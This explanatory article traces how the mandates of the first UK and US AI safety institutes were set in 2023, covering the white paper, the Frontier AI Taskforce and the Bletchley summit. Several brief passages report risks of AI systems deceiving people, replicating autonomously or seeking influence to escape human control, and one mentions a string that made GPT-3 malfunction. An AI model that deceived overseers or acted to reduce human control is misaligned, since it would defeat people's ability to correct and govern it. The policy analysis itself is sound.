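# How the mandates of the first AI safety institutes were drawn in late 2023

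## What a mandate decides, and AI policy at the start of 2023

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence and studies the harm it could cause. The first two date from the same week. On 1 November 2023, the United States announced the US AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency in the Department of Commerce. Vice President Kamala Harris presented it in London, in a speech about the full range of harm from AI, including harm people were already suffering. A day later, Britain launched the UK AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day and those about to exceed them. The institutes had almost the same name but were presented at events with quite different subjects, and whether their jobs also differed depends on their mandates.

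### The elements of a mandate

A mandate is what a government tells a public body to do. It sets which AI systems the body examines and which harms it looks for. It also sets the body's tasks (research, testing, writing guidance, advising ministers) and its powers when a company refuses to cooperate. The government must then decide separately where to place the body, whom it answers to and how much money it gets.

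*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 co-authors from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, sets out a wide range of possible powers. Companies might certify themselves voluntarily. A government might require them to register and report on their most advanced models, or give an authority the power to find and punish breaches of safety standards. The strictest option would require a company to have a licence to release such a model, and perhaps to build one. An institute with none of these powers can test an unreleased model only with the developer's consent.

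An institute's place in government matters because it determines who can redirect its work. A unit inside a ministry answers to a minister. NIST writes standards and guidance and cannot penalise anyone, so an institute inside it has no enforcement powers unless somebody adds them. Money matters less than the cost of AI development might suggest, because a public tester only has to run a finished model. Running a model is vastly cheaper than making one, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out. In evidence for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), Ben Brooks of Stability AI put the cost of training and developing GPT-4, one of the leading models at the time, at something like $100 million.

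The choice of which systems a mandate covers is easily confused with the choice of which harms it covers. The following two examples differ in both. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a UK government white paper (a formal statement of policy), describes a fictional firm called Good AI Recruitment Limited. Its software shortlists job candidates from their application forms and may discriminate against groups that employers have historically passed over. This is a narrow system causing an everyday harm. A chatbot that helps someone without training make a dangerous pathogen is a general system contributing to a possible catastrophe.

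The pairing is not necessary. An employer can paste job applications into a general chatbot and ask for the best five, and the chatbot may be as biased as the specialist tool. Narrow systems can also be very dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues cited an experiment in which researchers had a drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly.

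| | Discrimination | Weapons of mass harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow system** | Recruitment software that favours some groups | Drug-discovery system turned towards toxic molecules |
| **Frontier model** | General chatbot that ranks job applicants unfairly | General chatbot that helps a novice with a pathogen |

If a government limits its institute to frontier models, the institute covers the bottom row, which includes the biased chatbot. If it instead limits the institute to catastrophic harm, the institute covers the right-hand column, which includes the drug-discovery system. The government has to set both limits to restrict the institute to the bottom right-hand corner.

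### Foundation models, frontier AI and testing

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, which power chatbots, are the best-known kind. Developers usually begin by training the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a body of text. Brooks told the Lords that this text runs to hundreds of billions or trillions of words, and that the model is only one component of the chatbot people use. At the same hearing Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, said that the computing resources available to a given model had grown 100-million-fold in a decade. He expected the growth to continue, perhaps more slowly, because there was so much money to be made.

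Anderljung and colleagues used "frontier AI" for very capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put public safety at grave risk. Their examples were helping a non-expert to design and make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mounting unprecedented cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. The definition leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. They argued that anyone who builds a model to maximise toxicity intends the harm or can foresee it, so more targeted laws suit the case better.

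The word "could" is important in that definition. The paper said that no model then on the market appeared to have such capabilities, but that regulators should prudently assume the next generation might, so the category was a precaution against future models. It suggested identifying candidates by the amount of computation used in training, and mentioned an estimate of 10^26 arithmetic operations, perhaps more than any model had needed so far. It also conceded that its definition was too imprecise for use in regulation. The British government's definition for the Bletchley summit was based on capability and dropped the reference to danger, while the US government wrote a related category, the "dual-use foundation model", into an executive order.

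Someone has to test AI models if nobody knows in advance which ones are dangerous. An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines it at more length. Its examples of flaws that a red team might find include "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. A team can use the same method to look for racial bias or weapons recipes, so a government that gives an institute the task of evaluation has not yet told it which harms to look for.

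The limits of testing also bear on the mandate. Anderljung and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to test a foundation model exhaustively because it might turn out to do so many tasks well. Capabilities also change after release. Customers retrain models on their own data or connect them to other software, and users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step could improve its answers considerably. Years after GPT-3's release, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. An institute that may examine models only before release will miss such discoveries.

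### British and American policy before the institutes

On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, the British Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented Parliament with the white paper, a plan for regulating AI without an AI regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles, each in its own field:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
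- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The principles had no statutory force. The UK government expected to later require regulators by law to have "due regard" to them, but reserved the right not to if the voluntary arrangement worked. It rejected a new regulator for all of AI because it thought this would cause "complexity and confusion". It summarised its approach in the heading "Regulating the use – not the technology". Ministers explained that a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis.

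For Good AI Recruitment Limited, this meant that the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and the inspectorate for employment agencies might issue joint guidance on how to detect bias and how to let rejected candidates challenge a decision. The candidates gained no new rights or routes to redress at this stage. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, welcomed the idea of regulation but warned in the BBC's *UK rules out new AI regulator* of "significant gaps" that could leave harms unaddressed.

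Catastrophic risk had a small place in the plan. Ministers proposed a central function to keep a register of AI risks across the economy, which would include "high impact but low probability" risks such as biosecurity risks and existential risks (threats to the survival or future of humanity). They also saw that foundation models fitted the scheme badly, because one large language model can be used in a search engine, a medical device and a legal service at once, and so was unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. Even so, the UK government judged it "premature" to take specific regulatory action on such models. It would monitor them, perhaps by tracking the computing power used to train them, and it raised the possibility of compulsory reporting for models above a certain size. The proposed central functions did not include testing the models.

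The United States had two recent documents of general scope, neither binding. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It set out five protections: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The Blueprint covered automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. Even simple recruitment software fits that description.

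NIST followed in January 2023 with its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework has four functions, which are to govern how the organisation handles risk, map the context in which a system operates, measure the risks found and manage them. It covers bias and privacy as well as safety and security. The Federal Register text of Biden's later order lists both documents among the "important steps that have already been taken", in its passage on equity and civil rights.

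In early 2023 neither government had singled out the most capable models for regulation. The British plan was based on how a system was used and the Blueprint on how it affected people, while NIST's framework could be applied to any kind of AI. In July Anderljung and colleagues argued that rules for particular sectors were valuable but would probably miss some of the gravest risks. They wrote that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly during development, before a model is used in any sector. Safeguards against misuse can also fail after release, and models can spread beyond the people they were meant for. Outsiders posted the internal parameters of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, online within a week of its announcement, although Meta had offered them only to approved researchers. A regulator of hospitals or banks is poorly placed to deal with these problems.

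### The dispute over present and catastrophic harm

By then people were arguing publicly over which harms deserved attention. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed it. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

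In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, supplied the argument that the sentence itself lacks. He said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that it was not too early to "set up institutions so that AI risks don't catch us off guard". This case for preparation can hold even if the catastrophe is unlikely, provided the loss would be large enough. The release also called it "crucial" to deal with the harms that people already felt.

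Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, answered in Scientific American on 12 August. They asked for "grounded science that investigates real harms, not glorified press releases about existential risks". Their examples were wrongful arrests, widening surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. Their evidence was stronger because these harms had already happened, while the signatories were offering expert judgement about systems that did not yet exist. But Bender and Hanna also claimed that the future danger was imaginary, which a record of present harm cannot show.

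Other critics worried more about who controlled the technology. On the day the extinction statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it. They also noted that concern about extinction had already reached 10 Downing Street and a White House strategy document.

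A few weeks later the executive committee of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, issued its own statement. More than 250 members of the FAccT community signed it. The committee cited years of research on the harms of AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability" and called on policymakers to use the tools they already had. According to VentureBeat, the signatories included Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the White House on the Blueprint.

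Some researchers refused to choose between present harms and catastrophic risks. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued for discussing both, and Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the risks of current systems "should be urgently addressed". This position is easier to accept for AI policy as a whole, where different bodies can take on different problems, than for a single institute with a limited staff.

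The two statements also concern different parts of a mandate. The Center for AI Safety singled out one harm, extinction, while the FAccT signatories insisted on covering a broad range of systems. An institute could study every harm from frontier models, including extinction and discrimination, and Good AI Recruitment Limited's software would still fall outside its remit.

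## The British taskforce, April to October 2023

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, whose original job was to help Britain build and use foundation models. Ministers first mentioned the taskforce in March 2023 in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of Britain's security and foreign policy. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Donelan announced it on 24 April, less than four weeks after the white paper, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. By October its chair was describing it as a team for evaluating risks at the frontier of AI, and its original aims had become secondary.

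### The April plan and the turn to safety

The Taskforce received an initial £100 million to invest in infrastructure for foundation models and in procurement for public services, which ministers hoped would create opportunities for British firms. They expected to launch the first public-service pilots within six months. The government had also set aside about £900 million for AI research computing, including a supercomputer, and wanted the Taskforce to make sure that this money strengthened Britain's position in foundation models. Ministers spoke of "sovereign" capabilities, roughly meaning AI that Britain controls and need not rent from a foreign company. They cited research suggesting that broad adoption of such systems could triple national productivity growth.

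Safety was mainly a condition of adoption in this plan. Donelan called the safety and reliability of foundation models "the greatest capability we can develop", because the public and businesses would then trust the technology enough to use it. The UK government also wanted to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety". But the press release mentions no specific danger, such as a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, and its terms would have allowed the Taskforce to spend most of its money on chatbots for the health service.

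The emphasis had shifted towards safety by 12 June, when Sunak spoke at London Tech Week. In the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he said that the pioneers of AI were warning about threats to "our values and freedoms" and about "the most extreme risks of all". He listed safety research first among his plans and presented the £100 million as more funding for AI safety than any other government was providing. In April, the same money had been for infrastructure and procurement. The speech came two weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Sunak's mention of the pioneers suggests that such warnings had some effect on him, though it is harder to tell how much they changed the plan.

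### Hogarth's appointment and the Vaccine Taskforce model

Six days later the government named Hogarth as chair. He was an entrepreneur and investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, "a key focus" in the coming months would be safety research ahead of a global summit on AI safety. The Taskforce would also inform work on international guardrails, such as shared safety and security standards. Ministers still promised to seize AI's "extraordinary opportunities", but Hogarth's statement was about AI safety, which he called under-resourced.

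Both press releases described the new body as modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's supply of Covid-19 vaccines. The government said the AI body would have the same agility and "delegated authority", so that the chair could make decisions quickly. Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. These arrangements gave him freedom and attention inside government, but no authority over any AI company.

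The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) explained in its first progress report that its internal freedom also had limits. It was functionally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department's most senior official was responsible for the Taskforce's spending, DSIT ministers answered to Parliament for it, and the usual Treasury controls applied. The Taskforce called itself "a start-up inside government", but a minister could redirect or close it without new legislation.

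Hogarth had invested in some of the companies his team would examine. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in firms that built foundation models or safety tools for them. He later told the Communications and Digital Committee that the post was unpaid and that selling the shares had been "a reasonably expensive thing to do". Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, suggested that the department publish the steps it had taken, and he welcomed the idea.

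At the same hearing he recalled being told, when he took the job, to build a research team quickly to help the government "get to grips with the appropriate guardrails for this technology". He did not mention procurement or sovereign models as part of that instruction.

### The new name and the three missions

On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. In the first progress report, published that day, Hogarth gave "potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason. He wrote, for example, that an AI system that approaches human ability at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, and that one that becomes better at modelling biology could increase biosecurity threats. The taskforce argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for such risks, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

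Ministers gave Parliament a similar explanation on 19 September in a written statement, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (UK Parliament, 2023). They said the new name reflected the Taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI, and systems that could pose "significant risks to public safety and global security". Anderljung and colleagues had defined frontier AI in close to the same way in July. But ministers also said the £100 million was to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI", a purpose little changed since April.

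The change of name narrowed the range of systems more than the range of harms. "Foundation model" includes small and outdated models if they are general enough, while "frontier AI" excludes them. The reasons for the change were all about security, but the written statement also said the Taskforce's partners were expected to help assess "the major societal risks posed by AI systems". It also announced that DSIT had set up the white paper's central function for monitoring AI risks, which would draw on the Taskforce's expertise, so the Taskforce did not have to cover everything itself.

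By now the government was describing the Taskforce as having three missions:

- researching the safety of frontier AI
- identifying new uses for AI in the public sector
- strengthening Britain's capabilities in AI

The second and third remained from the April plan. A government announcement of 7 September, reprinted by the website Security on Screen, said that the Taskforce would build up its capacity for them "in the coming months", as its safety research got under way. Work on them never caught up with that research. When the government turned the Taskforce into an institute on 2 November, it left both with DSIT, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*.

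### Advisers, staff and partners

The Taskforce's appointments give a better idea of its scope than its name does. Three of the first seven members of its advisory board held security posts: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security. Two others were AI researchers. Bengio had signed the extinction statement in May, and Paul Christiano had led a team at OpenAI working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Bengio told UKTN (2023) that there had been "not nearly enough investment into protecting the public". The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also helping to prepare the summit as Sunak's representative.

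Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, was the exception. The Frontier AI Taskforce said she had been observing how conversational AI affected everyday diagnosis. This is an ordinary use of a general chatbot that can cause ordinary harm.

When Hogarth arrived in June, he found one frontier AI researcher in the department, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to work there and had three years' experience in the field. Eleven weeks later the Taskforce had ten people with what Hogarth called "real frontier expertise" and, by his estimate, 50 years of combined experience. Some came from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, others from the Center for AI Safety and similar non-profits. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, became research director.

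The first group of partners was similarly weighted towards severe risk:

- ARC Evals, a non-profit, assessed catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release for the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously.
- Trail of Bits, a security firm, would study what frontier AI meant for cybersecurity.
- The Center for AI Safety would help the Taskforce deal with the wider scientific community.
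- The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new ways of governing technology, would lend the Taskforce its two founders to help design "social evaluations" for frontier models.

The Taskforce also planned to work with Redwood Research and RAND, an American policy research organisation. Only the Collective Intelligence Project had a task explicitly about social effects, but its inclusion means the Taskforce was planning to test frontier models for social harm two months before the institute existed.

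None of this met concerns about AI in the workplace. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reported that the Trades Union Congress had launched its own AI taskforce in the same week to press for new laws protecting workers' rights. It planned to publish an AI and employment bill early in 2024.

### Hogarth's evidence to the House of Lords

Hogarth gave his fullest account of the Taskforce's scope on 12 September, when he appeared before the Communications and Digital Committee. He said its core objective was "state capacity", meaning enough expertise in the public sector to understand the technology and decide how to steer it. Universities had provided much of this expertise for earlier technologies, but companies had led the most advanced AI work for a decade and attracted many of the leading academics. OpenAI had released GPT-4 with a "system card"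 summarising its own safety tests. Hogarth thought such efforts were earnest, but that relying on them was untenable given how consequential the technology could be.

Baroness Harding objected to his choice of people. Another witness, Jean Innes, the incoming chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, had cited the Warnock report on human fertilisation and embryology as an example of careful preparation for a new technology. Harding pointed out that Mary Warnock was a philosopher, whereas the Taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Several members of the committee had spent months on online safety, including how to protect vulnerable people in everyday life. Harding asked whether the Taskforce would cover these issues or was "more narrowly focused" on national security.

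Hogarth asked for patience, since he was 11 weeks into the job and would announce more advisers. He said experts were giving briefings on potentially large increases in some national security risks, and that these risks also affected daily life. His example was the WannaCry ransomware attack, which he said had caused £90 million of damage and disrupted over 80 NHS trusts. The attack supports his point that a security failure can hurt patients, but it did not involve AI, so it does not show that AI was making such attacks more likely.

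His priorities did not fully match either side of that summer's dispute. He stressed that people might use AI to help them commit cyberattacks and biological attacks, but did not mention extinction. He also raised a harm that was already happening, saying that people had retrained openly available image models to produce child sexual abuse material. He used this to illustrate the risks of releasing models openly, and did not name it among the Taskforce's priorities.

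Harding then asked whether the Taskforce was there to reduce risks rather than pursue opportunities. "No, not at all", Hogarth replied. "It is a sequencing challenge." The team had chosen to begin with national security and would build capacity in other areas in parallel. He added that running start-ups had taught him that "if you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing", and the summit was seven weeks away.

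This is a good argument for a team of ten. But a temporary order of work can easily become permanent, because the first priority determines whom the team hires and what it becomes good at. Harding was already worried about this, and told Hogarth that he seemed to be building a single-discipline body. She doubted that AI researchers alone could devise proper guardrails. He answered that, as a first step, he was bringing AI researchers together with national security experts.

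The committee also asked what the money was for, and Hogarth said he had so far spent it mainly on recruiting researchers, who could earn ten times as much in the private sector. When Stowell asked if Britain would ever have a sovereign large language model, Hogarth called it an open question. He was unsure that training a leading model was a better use of public money than adapting an older open one. At the price Brooks had given for GPT-4, the Taskforce's initial budget would have paid for roughly one model, which rivals would soon have overtaken. Testing other people's models was far more realistic for a body of this size, although Hogarth did not give this as a reason for the change of direction.

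The other witnesses supported the Taskforce but had different ideas about what Britain needed. Brooks, whose company Stability AI publishes open models, divided the risks into three groups. The first was the use of an unsuitable model in a sensitive setting, such as a chatbot giving unreliable financial advice, which he expected existing regulators to deal with. The second was deliberate misuse, including disinformation, for which he wanted safeguards at several stages from the model to the social media platform. The third was the new and unforeseen capabilities of the largest models, such as help with making a dangerous biological compound, and he thought the Taskforce would mainly look at these. This division matches the white paper's approach and would leave most present harms to other bodies. Brooks also asked for public investment well beyond the handful of companies at the frontier,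 which would have benefited Stability AI.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, was more critical. He said an organisation can absorb a new technology by placing experts in the teams that will use it or by gathering them in a central group. A central group builds deep expertise faster but struggles to pass it on to everyone else, so its choice of projects matters a great deal. Lawrence had led a group that gave the Taskforce ideas on DSIT's behalf, including some that involved working with government call centres. He agreed that security was a current issue but wondered why the work was not in the Ministry of Defence. He also felt "a little annoyed" to hear that government lacked expertise, because he had advised it for seven years. The £100 million, which he understood to be spread over five years, was small compared with the roughly £7 billion a year that Britain's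 public research funder spends.

Innes welcomed the Taskforce because most advanced work was taking place in companies and the state needed a "step change" to keep up. The short-term risks she listed were mass disinformation, effects on the labour market and large-scale cyberattacks. Only the last was among the risks Hogarth had put first.

### The companies' promise of access

The Taskforce needed access to models to evaluate them, but the companies kept their most advanced models on their own computers. Sunak had announced in his London Tech Week speech that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Engadget noted at the time, in *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government*, that it was not clear what they would share. The Taskforce wrote of "deep model access" in September and "early and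 deeper access" in October.

The timing of access to a model is separate from its depth, meaning how much of the model the tester can inspect and change. A tester who gets a model before its release can warn of a problem while the company still has time to fix it. A company can provide access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the tester send requests and read the answers while the model stays on the company's machines. The tester can then learn whether the model will explain how to attack a computer network, but usually can't study its internal workings or retrain it freely. Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee that assessing a cybersecurity risk takes expertise in fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and in how far such methods can extend a model's abilities. A tester who can only ask questions may therefore underestimate what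 a determined attacker could do with the same model.

The details of the government's access to the companies' models were still unsettled before the summit. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* cited a Financial Times report that officials were still negotiating with the companies. According to DailyAI's account of the same report, Anthropic was considering giving access through an API, while the government wanted a deeper understanding of the models. A source close to the government said the companies were not being obstructive and had "reasonable concerns". On 30 October the Taskforce wrote that it had been working with the companies since June "to secure" the access, which suggests it did not yet have all the access it wanted.

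The Taskforce had to negotiate for access to models because it had no legal power to demand it. A company that delivered a model late or in a restricted form would not be breaking the law, though it might be breaking a promise. Ministers could do little more than embarrass the company or threaten to legislate, and that threat was weak while the government maintained that specific regulation of foundation models was premature. Only three companies had made the pledge. Openly released models, such as Meta's Llama 2, were easier to examine because anyone could download them, but by then it was too late to prevent their release.

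The argument that AI companies should not mark their own homework left a gap, because the Taskforce could judge a model neutrally and still depend on the developer to decide which model it saw, when, and in how much detail. The AI Safety Institute had the same problem. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers acknowledged that the institute's work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems" and said they would seek the access that companies had promised the Taskforce.

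### The second progress report and the research programme

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its second progress report on 30 October, two days before the summit. It had tripled the capacity of its research team in seven weeks, and the team now had 150 years of combined experience. The new recruits' backgrounds give a better indication of what the team was studying than these figures do. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had worked on the governance of highly capable AI. Rumman Chowdhury had led a team on ethics, transparency and accountability in machine learning at Twitter, and had helped run a large public red-teaming event that summer. She would work on safety infrastructure and on evaluating AI's "societal impacts".

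The Taskforce now had 11 partner organisations. The two latest were Apollo Research and OpenMined. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was helping the Taskforce understand how people might lose control of AI systems. OpenMined, a non-profit, would build technical infrastructure for safety research across governments. The Taskforce had also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol establish Isambard-AI, a planned supercomputer that would let the Taskforce run larger experiments.

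Hogarth's team expected a few companies to finish training considerably more capable models in the first half of 2024. It wanted independent experts to assess such models for harmful capabilities before and after deployment. Sunak announced on 26 October that the work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute.

The Frontier AI Taskforce planned to present the first results of its research programme on the opening day of the summit, in ten-minute demonstrations covering four areas of risk: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Societal harm was included alongside the dangers that had given the Taskforce its new name, but only where frontier systems caused it. The Taskforce hoped the demonstrations would raise awareness of frontier risk and of the need for coordinated action before companies deployed more capable systems.

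## The Bletchley summit and its Declaration

In September 2023 the British hosts chose to concentrate the summit, for which the Taskforce was preparing its demonstrations, on only part of AI safety, the risks that the most powerful systems create or make significantly worse. One example was easier access to information that could undermine biosecurity. The UK government published five objectives on 4 September. Ministers wanted countries to agree on the risks of frontier AI, set up a process for working on them together, identify what AI companies should do, and find areas for joint research, including on evaluations. They also wanted to show how safe development would help people use AI for good.

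### The scope note

On 25 September ministers explained their choice in the introduction to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). They started from a broad definition, under which AI safety means preventing and mitigating harm from AI. The harm can be physical, psychological or economic, and it can affect one person or the whole world. A recruitment program that discriminates against job applicants has a safety problem in this sense. But the summit itself would focus on two categories of risk:

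- misuse, for example when AI helps someone to carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, develop dangerous technology or interfere with a critical system
- loss of control over advanced systems, which people would want to keep aligned with human values and intentions

The UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which defined frontier models more narrowly as ones that exceed all existing models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* recounted the objection of Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute that "frontier model" was a moving target that excluded existing models from regulation.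 The British definition included GPT-4 because it covered models that match the most advanced ones. It was still a moving target, since GPT-4 would no longer qualify once better models appeared, even if people went on using it.

Narrow systems were also in scope if their capabilities were dangerous enough. The drug-discovery system that proposed chemical weapons in an experiment would qualify. Ministers reasoned that nobody could know how general the riskiest future systems would be, and that a general model might use narrow ones as tools. The organisers also limited which harms were in scope, and bias was not a focus for either narrow or general systems.

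They wrote that existing international processes and each country's own policies could best address risks such as misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, and that the summit should not duplicate this work. They did not claim that these risks were minor. They pointed to the work of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process abroad, and to the white paper at home.

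This is a reasonable way to plan a two-day meeting. Governments need each other's help against an engineered pathogen, which can cross borders, while a national court can hear an unfair dismissal case. But the argument assumes that the other forums will deal with the harms left to them. Among the critics, Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, said the white paper "makes no regulatory changes". Jack Stilgoe of University College London listed other possible priorities, including election misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy.

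The organisers published the programme on 16 October in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance. It was somewhat broader than the scope note. On the first day, four roundtables on risk would cover misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The session on society would include election disruption, bias, crime and online safety, and global inequality. Four more roundtables would discuss what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. On the second day, Sunak would meet a small group of governments, companies and experts. The summit would address societal harm only where frontier systems caused it, as the Taskforce's demonstrations had.

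### The October risk paper

On 25 October the UK government, which organised the summit, published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI models. It was not a statement of policy. The eight outside experts who commented on it disagreed about the danger. Bengio had signed the statement on extinction, while Arvind Narayanan had co-written a reply that questioned its urgency.

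The paper grouped the risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Its section on societal harms covered false and misleading information, disruption to the labour market, and bias. Models trained on books and online text absorb the stereotypes in them. Deleting race and gender from the data has generally not solved the problem, because a model can infer them from names, locations and other details. Biased decisions could do serious damage in areas such as recruitment, lending and healthcare.

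The paper also described discrimination by a biased model as a kind of alignment problem, because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The scope note, however, had used alignment to describe loss of control. If both are failures of alignment, researchers may need to study them together, and it becomes harder to leave one to the summit and the other to the OECD, though the organisers did not draw this conclusion.

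In its discussion of misuse, the paper said that existing models could give instructions for laboratory work, but that studies had not yet controlled for what a person could find with an ordinary web search. Experts disagreed about how much AI would add to the biological threat, and significant barriers to new laboratory work remained. In cybersecurity, models already saved skilled attackers time, but their value was limited because they often gave false or unhelpful answers. The paper predicted that they would become more helpful to attackers as they improved. Disinformation was a more immediate risk. In experiments with the larger versions of GPT-3, a model from 2020, people could tell machine-written text from human writing only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

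The section on loss of control described two ways it might happen. People might gradually hand over decisions to AI systems because these are cheaper or more effective, until taking control back becomes too costly. AI systems might also actively seek influence, which would require both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed despite countermeasures. Existing systems lacked that ability, and the authors called the catastrophic version of this risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed". They gave no probability and argued that the risk required further research however likely it was.

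The paper's account of testing was its most useful part for a future institute. Developers tested their models ad hoc, without established standards. Testers could not find every weakness by observing a model's behaviour, and nobody understood the internal workings of large models well enough to find the rest. Companies also had a reason to spend too little on safety, because the rest of society would bear much of the harm and because they were racing each other to release products. Governments had little capacity to check models themselves. These problems support the case for a public tester, but the limits of testing also mean that it could not certify a model as safe.

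The document called a loss of trust the "overarching risk" because it could permanently deny people the benefits of AI. Donelan had made a similar argument for the Taskforce in April.

### The open letter and the response

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC) coordinated the letter with Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) listed Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute among the signatories. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, the signatories also included the International Trade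 Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers, and Neil Lawrence, who had questioned the Taskforce's approach before the Lords.

The signatories objected to the summit's guest list as much as to its subject. They wrote that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules, while the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also criticised the organisers' preoccupation with "remote" existential risks when algorithms were already getting people fired and unfairly profiling loan applicants by identity or postcode. The letter also mentioned biometric surveillance, discredited forms of predictive policing, and pressure from a few large technology companies on artists and small businesses.

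They asked for a wide range of expertise and an "equal seat at the table" for the people most exposed to harm, both at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not ask Sunak to abandon frontier safety, and said that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks. This is plausible where the same tools help with both, such as ways to complain, liability rules and regulators that can punish a company. It is less plausible for testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, which requires specialists an employment regulator would have no reason to hire.

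Sunak had given his reasons in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, four days before the letter. Computer Weekly reported him as saying that existential risk was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialised. Hendrycks had made a similar case for preparation in May. Sunak also said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That argument justifies delay better for frontier models than for automated dismissal or unfair loan decisions, which researchers had studied for years.

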